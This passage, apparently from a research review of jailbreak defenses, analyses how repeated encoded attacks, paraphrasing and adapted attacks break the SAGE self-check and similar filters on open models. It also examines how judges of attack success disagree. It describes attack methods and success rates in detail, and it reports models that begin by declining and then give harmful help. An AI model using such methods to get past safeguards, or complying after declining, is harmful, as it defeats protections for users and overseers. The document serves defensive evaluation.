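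Where successes cluster, the vulnerable requests can break after few attempts. The typical broken request would take about 11 attempts on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with about 20 on Llama-3.1-8B and 50 on Gemma. A limit of ten attempts per request would therefore help least on Llama-3.3-70B, where it would reduce coverage from 22% to 13%. It would reduce coverage from 67% to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 15% to 2% on Gemma. To enforce the limit, an operator would have to recognize different attempts at the same request.

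Coverage was still rising when the experiment stopped, so some of the unbroken requests might have broken with more attempts.

In a further run on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 left the per-attempt success rate under SAGE practically unchanged, at 4.76%, but reduced coverage from 67% to 55%. The attack succeeded about as often, but on fewer requests. An operator who measured only the average per-attempt rate would have concluded that the temperature made no difference.

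### Separating the encoding from the variation

These results don't rule out the possibility that the encoding was incidental, and that any request would eventually get past SAGE if an attacker sent it a hundred times. The comparison with surface variation can't settle this, because that attack uses no encoding and also changes the prompt on every attempt, while the encoded attack repeats a fixed prompt.

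Zhang and colleagues therefore ran more combinations on Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each plain request a hundred times unchanged. They also had another model paraphrase each request a hundred times, and sent the paraphrases both as they were and in encoded form. For comparison, they tested the same attacks on a gate in which Llama Guard 3 screened each prompt before it reached the target. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts.

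| Form of the request | Prompt across attempts | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Surface variation | Changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrased | Changes | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Paraphrased, then encoded | Changes | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The first row shows that repetition alone does not explain most of the attack's success against SAGE. Sending the same plain version of each request a hundred times broke 7 requests, while sending the same encoded version a hundred times broke 67. The 95% interval for this difference of 60 is 49 to 70, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The attack still needs repetition, since a single encoded attempt succeeds less than 5% of the time.

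Part of the difference comes from the target model, because the encoding raised the number of broken requests from 52 to 95 even without a defense. The encoding also weakened SAGE's protection. SAGE prevented 45 of the 52 breaches with plain requests (87%), but only 28 of the 95 with encoded ones (29%).

Changing the wording of the encoded request had much less effect on SAGE. It raised the number of broken requests from 67 to 74, but the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 16, so there may be no effect. An attacker can apparently do nearly as well against SAGE by sending the same text repeatedly.

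The gate shows the opposite pattern. Paraphrasing encoded requests raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57, a difference of 44 (interval 34 to 54). Adding the encoding to already paraphrased requests raised it only from 52 to 57, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The gate usually gives the same result when it checks the same text again, but each new wording gives the attacker another chance.

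This contrast also suggests that the relative strength of the encoded attack depends on the defense. Repeating one encoded prompt breaks far more requests than surface variation does against SAGE, but slightly fewer against the gate (13 compared with 16). A developer who tested SAGE only with surface variation would see 3 broken requests, and one who tested the gate only with a fixed encoded prompt would see 13. Both would badly underestimate an attacker who paraphrases and encodes, because that attacker breaks more than half of the requests on the list against either defense.

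No experiment tested plain paraphrases against SAGE, so it is unclear whether rewording would help without encoding. Surface variation did no better than identical plain requests, which suggests rewording wouldn't help much, but paraphrases did far better than surface variation against the gate. The encoding's effect on the gate is also less clear than the comparison of 52 and 57 suggests. With a fixed prompt, encoding raised the number of broken requests from 5 to 13, but the target's greater weakness to encoded requests could explain much of that increase.

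All of these results come from Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which SAGE did worst, and use the encoding from before it was corrected. The correction lowered coverage by six to eight requests in the one condition where the researchers measured its effect. An error of that size couldn't explain a difference of 60, but it is as large as some of the smaller differences in the table.

### Other ways of combining attacks

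The experiment used only one encoding, but an attacker could choose from many. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) drew random combinations from 20 reversible ways of rewriting text and tried up to 25 of them on each of 320 HarmBench requests, against models without a self-check. A single random combination did poorly, but the full attack succeeded on 84% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88% against GPT-4o and 91% against Claude 3 Opus, all leading models at the time.

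Huang ran the target models at temperature zero, so the attack's extra chances came from new encodings, not from new responses to the same prompt. In a separate test, trying all 20 rewritings one at a time broke many more requests than the best one did alone, so different encodings evidently work on different requests. If that also holds under SAGE, the coverage that Zhang and colleagues measured with one encoding would understate what an attacker could achieve with several. They tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so their experiment also can't show how SAGE would perform on the much stronger closed models of late 2026.

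Combining attacks doesn't usually make them stronger, however. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied twelve simple ways of rewriting a request, including translation, paraphrase and fictional framing, two at a time. They tested all 132 ordered pairs on 520 AdvBench requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. They counted a pair as a success only if traces of both rewritings remained in the final prompt and the pair succeeded on more requests than either rewriting did alone. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of pairs met that standard, and none met it on all three models.

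Many pairs failed because one rewriting destroyed the other. For example, disturbing the characters first often left nothing for the second step to work with. Other pairs looked effective only because one of the two methods was already strong. Fictional framing alone succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, and adding it to a weaker method gave better results than that method alone, but generally no better than fictional framing alone. About half of the pairs preserved both rewritings too rarely for a fair test and were counted as failures. Excluding them roughly doubles the share of pairs that succeeded.

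Combining an encoding with repetition avoids this problem. A second rewriting can spoil the first, but another attempt doesn't change the results of earlier ones, so coverage can't fall. Against SAGE, surface variation added almost nothing to coverage, while repeated attempts with this one encoding succeeded on most of the listed requests for one model and a substantial minority for two others.

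## What counts as a successful attack

A request counts toward coverage as soon as a judge flags one response to it as a success. Repeated encoded attempts broke 67 requests under SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, a count based on 469 responses that GPT-5 mini alone classed as successes. Another judge can reach a very different total from the same responses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, and the measured success rate of one white-box attack ranged from 6% to 88%.

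### Four kinds of judge

The judge that takes the least compute is software that counts a response as a success if it doesn't begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. Davis and colleagues give the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The response instead warned parents about the danger, but it contained no listed phrase, so the software recorded a successful jailbreak. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a phrase list matched the majority vote of three experts on only 62 of 100 responses and wrongly counted 53.2% of the harmless ones as successes.

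A list of refusal phrases would not accurately measure SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B. Only about 32% of that model's responses to encoded requests opened with a refusal, so the list would put the per-attempt success rate near 68%, but the rate was 4.7% when GPT-5 mini judged the responses. The list would also miss some successes. Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of the successful responses on Qwen2.5-7B began by declining and then completed the task.

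A harm classifier such as Llama Guard doesn't depend on set phrases, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that it measures the wrong thing, since a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be written in neutral language. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. A phrase list agreed with the majority 56% of the time, the original Llama Guard 72% and Llama Guard 2 87.7%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, agreed more than 90% of the time.

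General-purpose models usually judge responses with a rubric, a written description of what counts as completing the request. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed one because many reported jailbreaks were "empty": the model seemed to comply but gave nothing useful. They found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to reduce its abilities. Their rubric gives a refusal zero and scores any other response on how specific and convincing it is.

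Mu tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had labeled. The best, JADES, divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It was right on 92.3% of the 400 responses in one set, and StrongREJECT's rubric was right on 89.5%. Judges that give a single overall verdict did worse. The second set contained 330 responses, none of them an outright refusal. Only 73 were successes, so a judge that never flagged a response as successful would have been right on 78% of the set. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5%, and about a third of the responses it flagged were failures.

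People disagree about what counts as a success too. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people gave the same label to only 76.0% of 288 responses. GPT-5 mini matched one of them on 82.3% and the other on 81.2%. In *GuidedBench* (2025), which supplies guidelines for judging, two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 responses. The two studies used different responses, but people probably disagree partly because nobody has told them exactly what a success is.

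### Responses that are hard to judge

Most tests of judges include many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrates on harder cases. It attacked four open models, kept the responses that StrongREJECT's judge flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection left out nearly all the easy cases, so this result doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time in general. But best-of-N search also selects for flagged responses, so its coverage depends on how these harder cases are judged.

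The same researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N search with surface variation from the highest rate to the lowest. It suits a search that stops at the first flagged response. When a request has several flagged responses, as the typical broken request did for Zhang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, at least one is more likely to be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several. This helps less when a judge keeps making the same mistake, which could easily happen with a hundred responses to one encoded prompt.

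Judge errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags. Suppose α is 50% for two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures on one system, the measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. Under a strong defense, α is close to zero and the measured rate may consist mostly of false alarms.

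Real judges vary in this way. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30 points on responses from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a response could add up to 24 points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed.

Chouldechova and colleagues add that a success rate means little without the number of attempts. They cite a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, but the first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while GCG had one.

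### Two judges and the same 310,000 responses

Zhang and colleagues measured how much their results depended on the choice of judge. They had two judges score the same 310,000 responses, 10,000 for each of 31 combinations of model, defense and attack. One was GPT-5 mini, which used HarmBench's rubric to judge whether the response completed the harmful task. The other was WildGuard, a harm classifier.

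The two judges agreed on 87.6% of the responses. That figure flatters them, because most responses under a good defense are refusals and any two judges will agree on those. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each flag a random 10% of responses, they agree on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two judges who each flag 10% of responses and agree on 90% would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The median kappa across the 31 combinations was 0.409. For comparison, Xu and colleagues measured 0.84 between people and 0.80 for the best automated judges.

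WildGuard usually flagged more responses than GPT-5 mini. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defense, WildGuard flagged 70% of the responses to encoded requests, and GPT-5 mini flagged 50%. WildGuard labels a response harmful if it contains harmful content or intent, and it uses the prompt as context. A model that works through an encoded request may restate the request as part of the programming task and add nothing of substance. WildGuard can flag that response because the harmful purpose is visible in the exchange. A completion rubric should not count it as a successful attack, since repeating a question doesn't answer it.

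The table shows how many of 100 requests each judge counted as broken within 100 attempts.

| Model | Defense | Attack | GPT-5 mini | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | Encoded | 67 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SAGE | Encoded | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | Encoded | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | Encoded | 15 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | Surface variation | 3 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SemanticSmooth | Encoded | 54 | 94 |
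| Gemma-2-9B | SemanticSmooth | Surface variation | 41 | 99 |

The largest gap, 58 points, is unrelated to encoding. Zhang and colleagues think WildGuard reacted to the request as restated in SemanticSmooth's paraphrases. For SAGE, the main result holds with either judge, since encoded requests still do far better than surface variation on Llama-3.1-8B. Among the smaller models, SAGE protects Gemma better than Qwen when GPT-5 mini is the judge, but Qwen better than Gemma when WildGuard is.

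Davis and colleagues designed a judge to avoid errors caused by repetition. One model call reads only the response and reconstructs the request it answers, ignoring anything the response merely repeats or refuses. Other calls check whether this reconstruction matches the original request, using similar decoy requests for comparison. For the attack whose measured success had varied by 82 points between judging models, the spread fell to 12. The method misses some real successes when a response contains too little to reconstruct the request.

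### The human check and its gaps

To check GPT-5 mini's verdicts against a person's, one of the researchers labeled 100 responses without seeing any automated verdict. The kappa between GPT-5 mini's verdicts and these labels was 0.68. Thirty of the responses were chosen because two other judges had disagreed about them, which probably lowered the kappa. Of the 100 responses, 33 involved programming-task encodings, the kind that matters most here.

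It covers little else about the experiment. The responses came from an earlier project on models that process images as well as text, so none came from the four models in the SAGE tests. No response came from a series of repeated attempts, and only two came from a model running SAGE. Only one person labeled the responses, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

The labeler had also classed 62 of the 100 responses as harmful, whereas GPT-5 mini flagged fewer than 5% of the responses to encoded requests under SAGE. A judge that does well when most responses are harmful can still produce mostly false alarms when few are. Gemma is the most extreme case, with only 22 of 10,000 responses flagged. GPT-5 mini can't have made many false alarms there, but a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% would account for all 22. A person could read those responses in an afternoon, which would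 be more informative than using another automated judge.

### Counting only actionable successes

Even a correct verdict of "success" doesn't measure how useful the answer is, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade every response it had counted as a success under SAGE. A response graded "scaffolding" has the structure of an answer, but filled with material such as placeholders, generic text or a restatement of the task instead of substance. A "partial" response is relevant but lacks the specifics that would make it usable. An "actionable" response names materials, quantities or parameters, or gives a concrete procedure for the task.

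| Model | Scaffolding responses | Partial responses | Actionable responses | Requests broken | Requests with an actionable success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 162 | 57 | 67 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 131 | 163 | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 72 | 36 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 1 |

More than half of the 469 successes on Llama-3.1-8B had no real substance. The completion rubric evidently reduces the problem of echoed requests but doesn't eliminate it, because some of the scaffolding only restates the task, and the human labeler's rules would have classed it as safe. Encoded programming tasks also make a model more likely to fill in a template, even when it has no content to add.

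On Llama-3.1-8B, the claim of a breach holds. The 95% interval for the 24 requests is 13 to 28, while surface variation broke 3 requests at any level of usefulness, with an upper bound of 8.5. Repetition still matters, since only about 0.6% of single attempts gave an actionable answer. On Qwen, the interval for the 8 requests is 3 to 13, which overlaps the range for surface variation (up to 3.6), so the advantage of encoded requests is likely but unproven. The 6 requests on Llama-3.3-70B show that usable answers can get through on a larger model, though not that they often do. On Gemma, one request with an interval of 0 to 3 is consistent with no usable breach.

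On the three models with enough successes to compare, the actionable share with SAGE was within 3.5 points of the share without any defense, so the grading doesn't suggest that SAGE lets through unusually harmless answers. Headline coverage therefore exaggerates usable harm for undefended models too. Even the 24 may overstate what an attacker could do, because an answer can be specific and still wrong.

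### A hundred copies of one attempt

Coverage can be wrong even when the judge is right about every response. For example, in the first version of the SAGE experiment, the hundred attempts at each request were copies of one attempt. The per-attempt success rates were still valid for a single greedy response, but coverage didn't measure the effect of repeated attempts. Such an error tends to make the defense look stronger, because a hundred copies give an attacker hardly more chances than one.

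To detect this error, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct responses among the N for each request, then dividing the median count across requests by N. The result should be close to 1. They audited 95 sets of results and found the error in every set where the encoding was fixed and in no others. The sets with the error included 6 of the 18 from the affected round.

A low value is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't always indicate a problem. A gate sends the same refusal every time it blocks a request, so a strong gate produces many identical responses. A high value isn't conclusive either, because a model can word the same refusal in many ways.

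Failed calls to the judge are another hidden source of error. HarmBench's evaluation software records them as "safe", so an outage or an exhausted budget looks like a good defense. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in the main tests by requiring all 10,000 judgments for each combination and allowing no guessed verdicts.

### Why coverage is noisy under a strong defense

On Gemma, the rerun broke 8 requests instead of 15 but had nearly as many successful responses as the first run, about 20 compared with 22. On Llama-3.1-8B, coverage changed only from 67 to 69 in a rerun.

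The difference comes from how many successes each broken request has. A request that succeeds on 10% of attempts will almost certainly break within 100 attempts in any run. One that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of breaking in the same number, so it will often break in one run but not the next. Under a strong defense, most requests that can break at all succeed about this rarely. The typical broken request on Gemma had a single success, so it no longer counted as broken if that one response was lost.

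Coverage is thus least precise for the defenses that look best, so a gap of a few requests between two of them doesn't justify choosing one over the other. Recording more attempts per request would make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 attempts, the coverage formula can estimate how often a random hundred of them would include a success. A request with ten successes among the 1,000 then adds about 0.65 to the count of broken requests, instead of 1 or 0 depending on luck.

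### Attacks adapted to the defense

Testing a defense against weak attacks makes it look stronger than it is, and this error can be larger than the one from lenient judges, who make attacks look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack.

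Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and gave them plenty of computing power. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defenses. Two defenses that add or mark text in the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The team verified the attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the results.

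A defense that resists many repetitions of a generic attack can evidently still fail against an attack designed to defeat it. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, GCG with 50 sampled responses succeeded on only 11% of requests to a model trained with circuit breakers. An attack that Nasr and colleagues trained against circuit breakers succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

None of the twelve defenses has a model judge a request for harm the way SAGE does, so these results don't give a success rate for attacks on SAGE. They do suggest that existing tests of SAGE may understate what an attacker could achieve. Ding and colleagues tested SAGE against seven existing attacks, and Zhang and colleagues combined an existing encoding with plain repetition, without using refusals to improve later attempts. Someone who studied SAGE's instructions and revised the encoding after each failure could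 probably do better than 24 actionable successes in 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B.

That attacker would also have to do more work. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort that takes, and most people who misuse a chat model won't train an attack. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

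## Why a model's own verdict gives way under repetition

An attacker who sends SAGE the same encoded prompt a hundred times sometimes gets harmful help after dozens of refusals. The attacker doesn't adapt the prompt between attempts, so the variation must come from the defended system. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model samples its verdict along with its answer, so every attempt brings a new safety decision. The other is that SAGE is only as strong as the target model's readiness to refuse a request once it has judged it harmful.

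### A new safety decision on every attempt

Under SAGE, the verdict may be only the opening words of the response. Ding and colleagues don't require the model to write out its analysis, which keeps the defense fast. A model that finds harm can therefore go straight to a refusal. The model samples those opening words the same way it samples the rest of the text.

Two checkers with the same error rate can offer very different protection against repeated attempts. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict in 2% of attempts. If the first always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, about 2 requests in 100 get past it, and repeating the other 98 never helps. If the second draws a new verdict each time, with a 2% chance of error on every request, an attacker who tries each request a hundred times gets at least one wrong verdict on about 87% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

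Ordinary refusals vary similarly. In Larsen's tests of undefended models, 454 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once in twenty responses. For half of these, an attacker could expect to need about two attempts or fewer. That figure is biased toward easy requests, because a request that succeeds less than 3% of the time would usually fail all twenty times and be left out.

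Earlier studies of repeated attempts traced the randomness to the attacker's variations, the target's answers and the judge's scoring. Zhang and colleagues add the defense as a fourth source.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Zhang and colleagues ran the encoded attack with the target at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0 to measure how much sampling contributes. They used the same encoded prompts, hundred attempts per request and judge in both runs. This round used the corrected encoding, so its results differ somewhat from the 67, 22 and 15 broken requests in the main test. The table shows how many of 100 requests broke at each temperature.

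| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 12 → 0 | 17 → 1 | 25 → 14 |
| LLM Self Defense | 88 → 43 | 58 → 31 | 97 → 77 | Not tested |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 21 → 17 | 20 → 16 | 18 → 15 |

The drop under SAGE can't all be due to the verdict, because temperature zero also removes most of the variation in the target's answers. An undefended model gives no separate verdict, so its drop gives an estimate of the effect on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues subtract it:

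net drop = (a₁ − a₀)/a₁ − (c₁ − c₀)/c₁

Here a₁ and a₀ are the numbers of requests broken with the defense at temperatures 1 and 0, and c₁ and c₀ are the same counts without it. For SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, the net drop is 43/59 − 13/96, or 73% − 14% = 59 percentage points. The next table shows all the net drops, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
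|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 59 (44 to 73) | 76 (68 to 85) | 82 (64 to 93) | 29 (3 to 52) |
| LLM Self Defense | 38 (26 to 49) | 23 (6 to 37) | 8 (1 to 16) | Not tested |
| SelfDefend | 25 (5 to 44) | −5 (−18 to 18) | 8 (−7 to 24) | 2 (−24 to 26) |

These drops are relative. In absolute terms, the number of broken requests fell by 23 for the undefended Gemma and by only 12 for Gemma with SAGE. A relative measure is reasonable because the number can't fall by 23 for a defense that lets 12 requests through, but when the starting number is small, a few requests can change the result a lot.

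### Who gives the verdict, and when

SelfDefend is the closest comparison to SAGE. Both ask a language model whether a request is harmful, but SelfDefend uses a separate shadow model. Zhang and colleagues ran the shadow model at temperature zero throughout, as Wang and colleagues had in their tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. SAGE's net drop was 34 points larger than SelfDefend's on Llama-3.1-8B, 81 points larger on Gemma and 74 points larger on Qwen, and all three intervals exclude zero.

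LLM Self Defense also uses the target model as the judge, but in a second call after the answer is complete. Its net drop was smaller than SAGE's on all three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAGE is weak because it combines screening and answering in one generation, not simply because it asks the target to judge.

That reading is plausible, but LLM Self Defense also differs from SAGE in that it checks the finished answer instead of the encoded request. It also gave Qwen almost no protection, with 97 requests broken at temperature 1 compared with 98 without a defense, so sampling had little protection to undermine.

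A small net drop doesn't make a defense safe. At temperature 1, SAGE let fewer requests through than SelfDefend on Gemma (12 vs. 21) and Qwen (17 vs. 20), although SelfDefend did better on both Llama models. An operator choosing between them should compare the number of broken requests at the temperature they plan to use, because the net drop only helps to explain that number.

### Whether the result is true by definition

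A critic could say that the comparison with SelfDefend proves nothing, because changing the target's temperature can affect only SAGE's verdict. SAGE gets its verdict from the target, while SelfDefend uses a shadow model that always runs at temperature zero.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their finding is the size of the effect. They divide each defense's net drop by the undefended model's drop. For SAGE, the result is 4.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma, 6.8 on Qwen and 1.9 on Llama-3.3-70B. For SelfDefend, it is 1.8, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Nothing in SAGE's design implies that removing sampling should affect it several times as much as it affects the model alone. They also argue that if the wording of SAGE's instructions were to blame, temperature would hardly matter, because the prompt is the same at both temperatures.

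The reply shows that the result is meaningful, but its size could have another cause. A request that breaks on half of all attempts will often still break at temperature zero, because harmful help may well be the model's most likely response, while a request that breaks on 4 attempts in 100 usually won't, because a safe response is much more likely. In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, encoded attempts succeeded about half the time without a defense, while the typical broken request under SAGE had 4 successes. The share of broken requests that no longer break at temperature zero should therefore be larger under SAGE than without a defense, whether the rare event is a wrong verdict or a harmful answer after a correct one. Subtracting the undefended model's drop doesn't correct for this.

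A sampled verdict is one good explanation for why successes are so rare and so widely spread. Under SelfDefend, a given encoded prompt should get the same verdict nearly every time, so the requests that pass can keep passing. But SAGE generates the verdict and the answer in one piece of text, with a single temperature setting for both. A more direct test would use SelfDefend and raise only the shadow model's temperature. If many more requests then succeeded, the sampled verdict would be responsible.

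### What the temperature test leaves open

Changing the temperature affects both how much a model's responses vary and how often it complies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the net drop as a measure of sensitivity to temperature rather than a breakdown of its causes.

Other studies disagree about whether lowering the temperature makes attacks more or less likely to succeed. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance with plain harmful requests, 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent. In Biroli's barrier model, by contrast, a lower temperature reduces the chance that any given prompt succeeds. For SAGE, the earlier run at temperature 0.5 lowered coverage but not the per-attempt success rate, as a loss of variety would. That run doesn't show that the success rate would stay constant down to temperature zero.

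Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation in a model's responses. Larsen sent each request five times at that setting. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. This remaining variation may explain why some requests still succeeded at temperature zero.

On Llama-3.3-70B, SAGE's net drop is probably above zero, but it is unclear whether it is larger than SelfDefend's, because the interval for its 27-point lead runs from −7 to 60. The estimate of SAGE's net drop also depends on the number of attempts. With fewer than a hundred attempts, it ranged from 11 to 35 points on this model, while on Gemma it stayed between 74 and 78. Four models, two from the same family, are not enough to show whether larger models are less sensitive.

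The test also covers only an attacker who never changes the prompt. Biroli separates two ways to spend attempts: trying N new variants of a request, and collecting M responses to each variant. If p is the chance that one response to a particular variant is harmful, the chance of breaking a request is

1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N

Coverage is the average of this over all requests. The encoded attack on SAGE uses one variant of each request (N = 1) and samples a hundred responses to it (M = 100). At temperature zero, those responses are nearly identical, so the attacker gets little more than one effective attempt. New variants would make the other attempts effective too, as they did when Hughes and colleagues varied the surface form of requests to undefended models.

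The counts of 16, 0, 1 and 14 at temperature zero therefore don't show how an attacker who rewords the encoded request would fare. Rewording added little against SAGE at temperature 1, but sampling already varied the outputs there. At temperature zero, rewording would be almost the only source of variation, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it there.

### Readiness to refuse

SAGE let 59 requests through on one model and 12 on another, a difference that sampling doesn't explain. Without SAGE, the four models were about equally easy to break. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily each model turns its own analysis into a refusal.

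They measured this by searching the first 400 characters of every response for standard refusal phrases. This method can miss refusals with unusual wording, but it doesn't depend on the choice of judge. The results come from the temperature-1 runs in the same round as the temperature test.

| Model | Refusals without SAGE | Refusals with SAGE | Median length with SAGE (characters) | Requests broken with SAGE |
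|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 33.3% | 1,436 | 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 69.5% | 399 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 97.3% | 435 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 97.3% | 459 | 12 |

Qwen and Gemma nearly always gave a short response that opened with a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B tended to write out the safety analysis as an exercise, note that the topic might be sensitive, and continue without refusing.

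The number of broken requests falls as the refusal rate rises. Before testing Llama-3.3-70B, Zhang and colleagues predicted that its result would lie between Qwen's and Llama-3.1-8B's, and it did. But the range from 17 to 59 is wide, and four models can fall into this order for other reasons. Most of the fall occurs between refusal rates of 33% and 70%, so the relation isn't proportional.

At temperature zero, both Llama models still had 14 or more broken requests, while Qwen had one and Gemma had none. These results suggest how the two explanations fit together. For some encoded requests, harmful help is apparently close to the Llama models' most likely response under SAGE, and making the models more consistent would not fix that. On Qwen and Gemma, the attacker depends almost entirely on the model producing an unlikely response.

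SAGE also protects models in ways other than refusal. In the main round, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.8% of encoded attempts, gave harmful help in 4.7%, and did neither in about 64%. Without a defense, roughly half of attempts succeeded. If SAGE only made the model refuse, about half of the 68% it didn't refuse should still have succeeded, for an overall success rate of about 34%. Much of the protection on this model seems to come from it writing a harmless analysis instead of the answer. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. It refused 96.3% of attempts, but a third of the few responses that didn't open with a refusal were successful attacks.

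When Ding and colleagues removed parts of SAGE, they found a similar difference between these models. The figures below are average attack success rates for two attacks, with one attempt per request at temperature zero.

| Model | Complete SAGE | Without the analysis | Without the response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 28% | 58% |

Llama depended more on the analysis, and Qwen more on the rule requiring it to refuse. The attack success rates count any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so they include harmless analyses. Without that rule, 86% of Gemma's responses to CodeAttack counted as successes, yet GPT-4o gave them an average harm score of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The sharp rise in attack success on Gemma when the rule was removed therefore overstates how much harmful help the model gave.

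A model's readiness to refuse can change with its instructions. Ding and colleagues also tested undefended models on requests disguised with ReNeLLM. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 60% of the requests it could recognize as harmful, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 6%. With SAGE's instructions, it is Qwen that nearly always refuses. An operator therefore can't predict how a model will behave with a self-check from how it behaves without one.

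### Self-screening and a fixed shadow model

If a self-check depends on the target's readiness to act, its strength should vary between targets when the target does the screening and stay about the same when a fixed outside model does. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a separate round with LLM Self Defense and SelfDefend, using the earlier version of the encoding. Software can count blocks, so the block rates don't depend on a judge either.

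| Target | Blocked by LLM Self Defense | Blocked by SelfDefend | Per-attempt success with LLM Self Defense | Per-attempt success with SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4% | 82.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 81.6% | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.7% | 81.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |

SelfDefend's block rate is constant across targets largely because the same shadow model checks the same encoded prompts whichever target it protects. The rate would probably vary if each target served as its own shadow model. In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's direct check let through 96% of the prompts from one automated attack, while GPT-4's let through 1%.

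The variation in self-screening is more informative, but it could come from the judge or the text, since each target judges its own answers and both change from one row to the next. Phute and colleagues found that the text can make a large difference: Llama 2 raised far more false alarms on GPT-3.5's harmless answers than on its own.

Block rates also don't show whether a check stops the right responses. On Qwen, about 46% of the answers that passed the model's own check were successful attacks, compared with 50% without a check, so the check removed answers almost regardless of whether they were harmful. When SelfDefend checked the same model, about 23% of the answers that passed were successful attacks.

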